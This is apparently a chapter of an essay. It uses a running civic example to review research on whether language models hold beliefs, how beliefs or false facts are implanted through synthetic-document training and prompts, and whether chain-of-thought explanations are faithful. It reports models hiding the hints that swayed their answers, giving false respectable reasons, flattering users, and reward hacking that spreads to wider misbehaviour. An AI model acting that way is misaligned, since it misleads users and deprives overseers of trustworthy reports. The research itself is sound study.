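If Ana lets the model fill in the consultation form or plan a street festival for her, its choices will matter more than its statements. Geng and colleagues measured both. To measure choices, they asked models which action they would take or gave them tasks in which each option implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for instance, fits with supporting veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed less than its statements (40.6 per cent against 54.7), while Claude 4 Sonnet's changed more (40.0 against 24.9). A model that has told Ana it now supports the plan may still choose a festival site with a large car park.

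Smolin and Wilder studied this link more precisely in their experiment on kidney disease, Werewolf and social science. For each case, a model gave 16 outputs: a probability, two ratings on five-step scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They inferred a degree of belief from some of these outputs and used it to predict the others.

The prompts for twelve of the decisions described the stakes in different ways. For example, one prompt tells the model to order a kidney test if the chance of disease is above one third. A second says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. A third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who wanted the best average result would make the same choice all three times.

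The degree of belief, here that the patient is sick, is a number between 0 and 1 called *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder's formula is:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers α and β, which the researchers estimated from other cases, describe how the model turns belief into action on that question. Together they fix a threshold, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes around it. Suppose the threshold is one third, or odds of 1 to 2, and β is 3. A patient with a *z* of 0.5 has even odds, twice the odds at the threshold, so the odds of a yes are 2³ to 1, a chance of about 89 per cent. A patient with a *z* of 0.2 has half the odds at the threshold, and the chance of a yes falls to 11 per cent. If β were only 1, the chances would be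 67 and 33 per cent, and *z* would predict what the model does much less well.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of their variation. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

Smolin and Wilder then used the formula to predict decisions in a field, and under a description of the stakes, that they had left out when fitting it. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but lost much more accuracy for the weaker ones. Weaker models also often said yes only at a higher probability if the prompt called the decision a bet, an effect largely absent from the strongest models. So on questions of fact like these, the best models' views survive a change of wording and stakes.

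Ana can use this result without running 16 prompts, because for the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. She could ask the model how likely the closure is to cut pollution in the centre within a year, then check whether its decisions fit that number.

She should keep to one conversation, however. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and gave them all 16 prompts after each round of reasoning. A model's answers usually predicted its other answers from the same round better than those from a different round, sometimes by a wide margin. The model's degree of belief had changed as it reasoned, although the separate rounds still had much in common.

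In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions use information that their stated probabilities leave out. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. A model might give many patients a 30 per cent chance of disease but choose to treat only some of them. If those it treats are sick more often than the rest, its decisions used information missing from the stated probability. This happened in their tests, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

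People don't fully meet this standard either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a health programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average result. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, most people chose the gamble. People may also misreport what they believe, as Geng and colleagues note, or act against it because of how they would look to others. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's stated leanings predicted their choices in 29 of 30 tasks. That was an easy test, since participants stated their leaning just before they chose. Over a longer gap the prediction could fail. For example, Ben might tell Ana in May that he will cycle to work and still be driving in November.

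In a blog post, Wilder argues that we need some standard of rational behaviour to ascribe beliefs, even though nobody fully meets it. Without one, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. He adds that being predictable is not enough for something to count as having beliefs, since we can reliably predict what a vending machine will do without supposing that it believes anything.

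### Saying it, holding it and revising it

When Ben says that the centre should close, he also presents himself as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore showed this with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models. Like people, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. The models accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. The increase averaged 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first.

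Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what a speaker would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker must be in to say those things. The two sets of answers were inconsistent with each other. Some models also mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker must believe.

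This matters because an assistant may tell Ana, "I don't have personal opinions, but closing the centre would be the better choice." If Ben said that, she would ask him what he meant. With the model, both the disclaimer and the recommendation may be only habits from training. The experiment tested how models judge other speakers, so it doesn't show whether a model means what it says. Ana can learn more by checking whether the recommendation predicts the model's other answers and choices.

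A belief also has to survive alongside the believer's other beliefs. The model might be as sure that the closure would cut pollution as it is that Paris is in France. But if it also thinks that drivers may circle the ring road looking for a parking space, its belief about pollution is easier to upset. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this difference in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They use probes to read from a model's activations which claims it treats as true, false or neither. They then pair each belief with every other claim the model does not reject and check whether the belief survives. A belief's stability is the share of pairings it survives, so one that survives 88 of 100 scores 0.88.

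Across 12 models, beliefs about where cities are scored about 0.88 on average, and beliefs about what drugs treat scored about 0.71. Among beliefs that were equally strong on their own, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. This could help Ana predict which of the model's opinions will change when challenged, although the study tested only factual claims. She could ask the model what other effects the closure would have and look for predictions that count against its answer.

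According to Bayes' theorem, when we get new evidence, we should multiply the odds we give a claim by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ana gives odds of 1 to 2 that the closure would push traffic into the poorer district. A study then gets a result that is four times as likely if the closure would do this as if it wouldn't. Her odds should become 2 to 1.

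Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models with up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, the model had to guess a speaker's favourite novelist before and after a remark about the speaker's taste in books. The changes the models made correlated with those Bayes' theorem required, at 0.48 for a very small model and up to 0.74 for the largest. But all of the models updated too little. Even in the largest, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four would typically have multiplied them by about two. These models were small and had not been trained as assistants, so current assistants may do better or worse.

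People make different mistakes. Research that Conlon and Schwardmann review suggests that people tend to read new information in favour of what they already think, and sometimes give good news more weight than bad. Ana might dismiss the traffic study because she has campaigned for the plan for two years. A model that changed its view half as much as it should after every study would also be too favourable to the plan after this one. Ana and the model would then agree, but they would disagree after a study that supported the plan, because Ana would give it too much weight and the model too little.

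### A coherent view that Ana does not share

A model could pass all of these tests and still agree with the taxi driver rather than Ana. A high score on Smolin and Wilder's test shows only that the model's answers are consistent with each other. To find out whether they match Ana's beliefs, someone would have to ask her the same questions, infer her degree of belief about each case, and compare it with the model's. With 16 questions on each of 500 cases, she would have to give 8,000 answers. She might manage 320, enough to cover 20 forecasts about her city, though unlike the model she would remember her earlier answers.

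Even then, the comparison would need to cover thresholds as well as beliefs. Suppose Ana and the model both see a 30 per cent chance that the closure would push exhaust into the poorer district. If she would drop the plan at 20 per cent and the model only at 50, they disagree about what to do despite sharing the belief. With the same thresholds, if she puts the chance at 10 per cent and the model puts it at 40, both support the plan. The model would then give the matching yes to her original question, although they disagree about how likely that harm is.

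The question of whether the centre *should* close also differs from whether a patient is sick, because no later result will settle it. Ana can still check for coherence by asking both the model and herself about many similar plans. She may find her own answers inconsistent, since the people who faced mirrored dilemmas in Su, Liu and Hu's study took the same side only about a third of the time. If her answers change with the wording and the model's do not, the model fails to match her by being consistent.

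## Does training on a person's words instil the beliefs behind them?

If no existing model shares Ana's view, she could try to create one by training a model on her writing. But the model might learn only her words. A child who hears her father swear at drivers every morning may come to share his opinion of cars, or she may just pick up the swearing. We could find out by watching her do something he never commented on, such as planning a toy town.

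Researchers run the same test on a model by training it only on what someone with a certain belief says in one kind of situation, then checking whether its answers change in other kinds. Suppose the training text contains only Ana's first reactions to traffic news. If the model has only learned to copy them, its answers about how a city should spend a windfall may change, but in no particular direction. If it has picked up her grumbling tone, it will complain more about everything, including the car plan. If it has acquired her belief, its answers in other situations should move towards that belief in particular.

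### Six beliefs about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran this test with people's beliefs about themselves. They took their predictions from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, and also the rules she lives by, how she copes, what she notices and remembers, and how she explains events. If she misses a bus, she might think "I can't even catch a bus", remember other times she was late, and blame herself rather than the timetable.

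Wu and colleagues used six core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, in answer to questions such as "What went through your mind?". The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions. The researchers then made six versions of each of ten open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, by training each version on the reactions for one belief.

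Clinicians wrote 96 situations for the test, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Sixty of the situations called for kinds of reply that the training questions had not, such as a description of oneself, a way of coping or an explanation of what had happened. The researchers counted the reply with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length, as the model's choice.

Before training, the models chose each belief in 16.7 per cent of cases on average. After training, all ten chose the trained belief more often on these sixty questions, by 14 to 24 percentage points, but still in only 31 to 41 per cent of cases. The shift was fairly specific to the trained belief, which made up 46 to 52 per cent of choices with the same positive or negative slant as the training. An even split between the three beliefs would give 33 per cent. Training on "unlovable" was an exception,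 since it increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not produce the shift. In all 18 comparisons, a model trained on a belief chose it more often than one trained on neutral replies.
- No test reply appeared word for word in the training text. The third of questions whose matching replies most resembled that text shifted by 39 points, but the third with the least resemblance still shifted by 15.
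- A general turn towards positive or negative replies accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the changes. Taking the trained belief into account as well raised this to 40 per cent.

So similar wording and general mood explain some of the shift, but not all of it.

The size of the shift also depended on whose reactions the sentences were supposed to be. In one Llama model, it was 22 points when they were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. But in each case, the training changed what the model said about other people roughly as much as what it said about itself. By contrast, people who feel incapable don't usually conclude that everyone else is incapable too.

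### Saying "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues also tested how the models behaved, using factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option. They counted only questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered correctly without that option. On these, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know". For one Qwen model, the "incapable" version chose it 20.3 per cent of the time and the "capable" version 3.6 per cent.

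The training text contained no quiz questions, and "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies. The researchers had predicted the effect before they tested for it. They also correctly predicted that models trained on "worthless" would be less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest. Their other predictions were less accurate. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect on behaviour, and models trained on positive beliefs were more willing to accept a bad deal, not less willing as predicted.

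Training a model on a person's messages could instil one of their beliefs and also make the model less like them. For example, if Ana often writes that she is hopeless with money, the model might become less willing to answer questions about history, which she knows well.

### A designed belief is simpler than a person

GPT-4o, rather than a real person, wrote the training text in this experiment, and each set expressed a single belief about the self. The trained models had more clear-cut beliefs than the 515 adults who took a Chinese version of the test. Adults who often chose a belief on one kind of question chose the same belief somewhat more often on other kinds. But this pattern barely distinguished between negative beliefs. Someone who chose "incapable" replies on one kind of question was about as likely to choose "worthless" replies as "incapable" ones on another.

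Ana's messages would express many beliefs at once, which would probably make each one stand out less after training. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies with replies expressing other negative beliefs, the trained belief stood out less than when they used neutral replies.

The trained beliefs were also less sensitive to circumstances than a person's usually are. Ana, for example, may feel incapable when doing a tax return but capable on a bicycle. To check the models' sensitivity, the researchers measured how likely each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something", and subtracted this from its score in the test. In one Llama model, the shift fell from more than 20 points to about 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief. Much of what that model had learned was therefore a tendency to give a certain kind of reply whatever the prompt.

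### The wrong thing can spread

A change that spreads beyond the training topic is not necessarily a belief. Training on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others, such as cookery and DIY. If *p* is the rate of unsafe answers in the trained field and *q* the rate in another field, the two roughly follow a straight line:

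Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly a change in one field carries over to the other. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when training changed only a network's first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rise from 50 to 84 per cent and unsafe DIY answers start at 20 per cent, the DIY figure rises to about 42 per cent with a slope of 0.63 and about 32 per cent with a slope of 0.37.

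Sycophancy spread even more easily. Models trained to flatter users on legal questions did so about as often on finance, security or sport. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant always gives in to Ana about the car plan might therefore also give in to other people on other subjects.

Training could also give a model opinions that the person doesn't hold. A model trained on Ana's case for a car-free centre might pick up the opinions that usually go with it, including a liking for cycle lanes, even though she doesn't like them. To check for this, researchers could train a second model on the writing of a supporter of the plan who does like cycle lanes, and ask both models about cycle lanes.

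### Belief depth

A belief should also survive some argument, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with false claims about the world. They measured belief depth by how far a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, how well the claim withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents known truths.

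They chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Some were technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

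The researchers tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. They edited the weights directly, using a method that replaces one stored association, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake, with another. They also used synthetic-document training, in which one language model writes texts that treat the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and another is trained on them. For each claim, they used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

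One false claim used in the tests was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had absorbed the claim would allow for hotter ovens in all three. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

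Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both generalized well, except with the least plausible claims. When challenged, the prompted models often stopped asserting the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept asserting it and sometimes urged the challenger to accept it.

### Why the prompted claims gave way

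This is probably because a prompt adds a claim to the text the model is reading but doesn't change its weights. When the model writes software for an oven, it can take the temperature from the prompt. When someone tells it to answer according to what it really believes, it can still use what it learned about baking in training, which points to 350°F. People can do this too. If Ana asks Ben to argue the taxi drivers' case for an evening, he might answer all her questions in character, but he would stop as soon as she asked what he really thought.

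A further experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this explanation. They told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on documents did not show the same drop, which suggests that they weren't merely pretending. Extra reasoning made little difference to them either. A Qwen model trained this way kept its false claims about as often after 1,200 tokens of critical thought as after none.

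Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in related tasks. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Ben, however, would care a great deal whether a claim about exhaust came from a university or a leaflet, and models can take a source's reliability into account when they read about it in a conversation.

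### Why claims against basic knowledge stayed brittle

The documents worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. After training, the model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A student might similarly use a memorised formula in an exam and still be able to recognise that it is wrong.

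Forty thousand documents are few compared with the text from which the model first learned physics. The correct law also fits with much else that the model learned, such as how planets move, so the model has a lot of material from which to reconstruct the truth. It has no such material about an event after its training ended, and much less about a golfer's decision. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer was a good predictor of how well the training would work, accounting for around 60 per cent of the differences between claims on most measures.

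The internal tests gave a similar result. A simple probe classified most implanted claims as true, including those implanted by prompting. A stricter probe could still distinguish most implanted claims from real knowledge, but not the most plausible claims that the researchers had implanted with documents.

All of these claims were about isolated matters of fact, which Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation because some uses would require implanting values. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to implant something closer to a value. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training task by exploiting a flaw in it, and models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to reveal such flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to exploit flaws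 without misbehaving more generally, but the training did not prevent this. Ana's belief that the centre should close is also partly a value, so success with cake temperatures may not carry over to it.

### Can a prompt produce deeper belief?

Synthetic-document training must be repeated for each new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false claims, placing the relevant claim in the slot before each document, and tested it on new claims. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and neither its answer nor its reasoning named the prompt as the source.

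By this measure, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights believed the new claims in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. In a separate test, a user objected twice and said that reliable sources stated the opposite. The original model kept the false claim in 0.6 per cent of these conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the trained model. Further training that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the slot raised this to 55 per cent. Models trained on documents about one particular claim still held that claim more firmly than this model did.

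However, as Sutradhar and Roger point out, the reward could teach a model to stop mentioning the slot without making it believe the claim any more than before. Their readings from inside the model are some evidence against this, as they found little sign that it was treating the claims as false. But a larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on about 90 per cent of the claims and did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20 per cent of cases, so it seems mostly to have been following the slot. A sensible person treats news from a stranger the same way. Ben might plan his evening around a reported road closure and still say he had only heard about it from a man at the bus stop.

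Training on false claims can also affect a model's judgement of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models how likely it was that invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The original model's average estimate was below 1 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for models trained on documents about a single false claim, and 12 per cent for the model with the slot.

### Two ways to make Ana's twin

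Ana could make her twin by prompting or by training. A prompted twin can still say what the model would otherwise say about cars, so the taxi driver could probably get it to drop Ana's opinions by telling it to stop pretending and say what it really thinks. Her opinions could still affect much of what it does. Putting a core belief in the prompt reproduced 14 of the 16 behavioural effects that Wu and colleagues checked. When Ana changes her mind, she can also correct a prompted twin by changing a sentence, whereas a trained twin may need more training.

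If training works, the model relies partly on her view when someone challenges it. The view may also appear where she doesn't want it. Slocum and colleagues' models, when trained without precautions, sometimes mentioned an implanted claim when answering questions that had little to do with it. A twin trained mainly on her campaign writing might therefore bring up parking when someone asks about restaurants.

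But it is far from clear that her own messages would be enough. The successful experiments used hundreds of replies that all expressed one belief, or thousands of documents that all supported one claim. Ana may have mentioned the car plan in thirty messages among thousands about dinner and lifts to the airport. This may be why the twins Guo and colleagues trained on one volunteer's messages mainly picked up writing style. Ana could have a language model write thousands of documents based on her opinions, but the twin would then learn that model's version of her opinions.

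A deeper belief might not match Ana's more closely, either. A model scores higher on belief depth if it keeps a claim when someone argues against it, and Slocum and colleagues' models kept false claims even against good arguments. Ana stopped supporting the plan after the traffic study. A twin that held her original view as firmly as those models held their false claims would still support the plan, so on that question it would match Ben better than Ana.

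## Does the model reach the view by the same reasoning as the person?

To predict what would change someone's view, Ana needs to know the reasons for it. She can ask, but the stated reason may not be the real one. Ben, for example, says "air quality", but his real reason is that he wants café tables. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

### Planting a reason

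Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, in a trace that users may see in full, in summary or not at all. If asked about the car plan, such a model might write that the centre is polluted, that closing it would help and that the buses could cope, and then answer yes. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) objects to calling this reasoning, because he thinks the word describes only the format of the output. Whatever we call the steps, we can ask whether they produced the answer.

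Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step makes a difference. If the model would still say yes after writing that the buses could *not* cope, the step about buses is idle.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else, such as Ana's obvious hope for a yes.
- The steps include every cause that mattered, though not every computation.
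- The steps follow proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning omits a cause of its answer, researchers usually add a known influence to the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

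This happened in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently do better. The rate also varied with the hint.

| What the hint said | How often the trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
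| Tags in the question mark this option as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least are the most like Ana's situation, since an assistant may repeat her opinion or something it told her earlier.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring. Young's other method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, put the rate for the expert hint at 97.3 per cent. A trace can mention the professor without identifying the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Earlier research found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, partly, he suggests, because his hints were more explicit.

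Ana will often read only the final answer, which is less likely than the trace to mention the hint. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93 per cent of traces and none of the final answers mentioned it.

### People give reasons that were not theirs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by working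 out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would. A language model is trained on a vast number of such explanations, so it should also be good at producing plausible ones.

In a 2005 experiment on what they call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch no more than about a quarter of the time. Some sincerely explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been why they chose the other face.

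It also works with opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire about moral issues that secretly reversed some of their answers after they had filled it in. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. If someone secretly reversed Ana's answer about the cars, she might defend the taxi drivers' position quite well.

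Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran a somewhat similar experiment on three reasoning models. They asked for lists that almost always included a particular name, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a reason for omitting that name into the model's reasoning trace, as though the model had written it. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The models then included the expected name in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

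When Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, the models seldom gave the inserted reason if it was extreme, doing so in 1 to 18 per cent of cases. When the reason was mild, Qwen3-8B gave it in 14 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 71 per cent. Otherwise the models tended to offer a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

The comparison with choice blindness is inexact because Johansson and Hall's participants defended a choice they had not made, whereas the models made the choice and gave the wrong reason for it. The stocking study is a closer match, although the shoppers had probably never thought about position, while the models' actual reason was written in the trace. But a person whose real reason was hatred of humans might not admit it either. Neither Young nor Hao and colleagues tested people, so we can't tell from their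 results whether models explain themselves worse than Ben does.

### Leaving a reason out

An explanation can leave out a cause and still be true. If Ben tells Ana he wants cleaner air, and he does, his explanation is true even though it leaves out the tables. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any description of a network's computation in a few sentences leaves something out.

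The researchers tested three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the answers influenced by a hint failed the hint test, meaning that the written steps never mentioned the hint. They then replaced the whole chain of thought in these failures with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Where an answer changed, the written steps had affected it even though they left out the hint.

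Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question, reasoning that a model that left out the hint only to be brief would eventually mention it. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But Ana usually reads one answer, and if each attempt had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still include a mention about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For hints hidden in tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

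They are right that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false, but it matters a lot which reason is missing. Ana loses little if the model leaves out a minor point about delivery vans. But if it leaves out that she had said she wanted a yes, its mention of cleaner air may mislead her about what it would tell the taxi driver, even if cleaner air was one of its real reasons.

### Four tests that don't rely on explanations

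Ana can skip the explanation and look at what changes the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min" but did not use them that way. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

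**One test is to remove or reverse a supporting fact.** Ana could add to her question that nearly all the cars in the city are already electric and the air in the centre is clean. Suppose the model said yes 18 times out of 20 before and now says yes 5 times. Its answer depended on pollution, as hers did. If it still says yes 18 times, pollution may have had no effect, or it may matter but safer streets may be enough on their own to produce a yes. Ana can tell these apart by removing each reason separately and then both together. She can also make an irrelevant change, such as renaming the mayor, as a check, because Karvonen and colleagues found that slight changes in wording shift some outputs for no apparent reason.

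One test is to give the model new evidence. The most useful evidence would move people with different reasons in different directions. After the model has said yes, Ana could tell it about a study which finds that closing a centre doesn't change air quality but raises café takings by a fifth. Her own support would fall and Ben's would rise. If the model lists Ana's reasons but supports the plan more strongly after reading this, it is reasoning more like Ben.

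**Comparing errors** can help show whether the model and the person reason the same way, because different procedures often produce different mistakes, as with the shopkeepers' abacus and paper. Suppose Ana and the model each get 80 out of 100 factual questions about traffic right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If they are both wrong on 15, they may share a way of thinking, or those questions may be hard. Their wrong answers help to distinguish these explanations. Ana tends to assume that every car from a closed street will use the next street along, and forgets that some people will leave the car at home. A model that makes the same assumption will overestimate the traffic in the same places, while a model that recalls published figures won't.

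**Compare trade-offs.** Ana and the model may care about the same two things but not equally. Let *c* be the amount by which a plan cuts exhaust in the centre, and *e* the amount it adds in the poorer district to the east. A simple model of someone's choices is:

logit Pr(yes) = *w*₁ × *c* − *w*₂ × *e*

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each consideration counts. Suppose both of the model's weights are 1, while Ana's are 1 for the centre and 2 for the east. A plan with a *c* of 10 and an *e* of 3 gets a score of 4 from Ana and 7 from the model, so both will almost certainly say yes. If *e* is 7, Ana's score is −4 and the model's is 3, so she has about a 2 per cent chance of saying yes and the model 95 per cent. If *e* is 12, both will probably say no. Ana and the model clearly disagree only about plans that add to the east between half and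 all of the exhaust they remove from the centre. Ana could ask the model about dozens of other plans without finding any difference.

These tests can show that the same facts affect the model's answers and Ana's about equally, but none of them proves that the model and Ana go through the same steps. Ana could hope to learn roughly as much about Ben.

### Agreeing on the facts but not the verdict

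Fitting weights like these to real choices shows how much disagreement comes from different priorities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 language models that judge other models' answers. Each model compared 50,013 pairs of answers, choosing which was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail.

When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the comparisons of individual qualities, such as which answer was more specific. The figure is 83.6 per cent if it includes two models whose judgements depended too much on which answer came first. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two replies about exercising at home. All 19 rated one reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgement on insight rated the other more insightful. They seem to have differed over which quality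 to give more weight.

Seven human raters showed the same pattern in a much smaller test. On 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, the raters agreed on the better answer 57.6 per cent of the time and on the separate qualities 92.8 per cent of the time.

Different priorities only partly explain why models prefer different answers. When models disagreed on which answer was better, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time, and accuracy weighed heavily in their choices. Even when two models could be compared on at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of them, they preferred different answers in 14.5 per cent of cases.

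A model can also reach similar judgments to a person's by different reasoning. In *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru and colleagues compared models' ratings of how reliable news sites are with experts' ratings. The ratings largely agreed, but the criteria behind them seemed to differ, with the models apparently relying more on associations between words. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a written list of criteria. Its verdicts moved closer to the reference verdicts, but its fitted weights moved further from the weights that best accounted for those verdicts. So if Ana corrected an assistant until it voted as she does, it might be no closer to weighing things as she does.

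### Good reasons and right answers

Thorough reasons are weak evidence that a model used them to reach its answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases and asked it to write a legal assessment of each and predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments of 22 cases with the court's own and scored how comprehensive each step was, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

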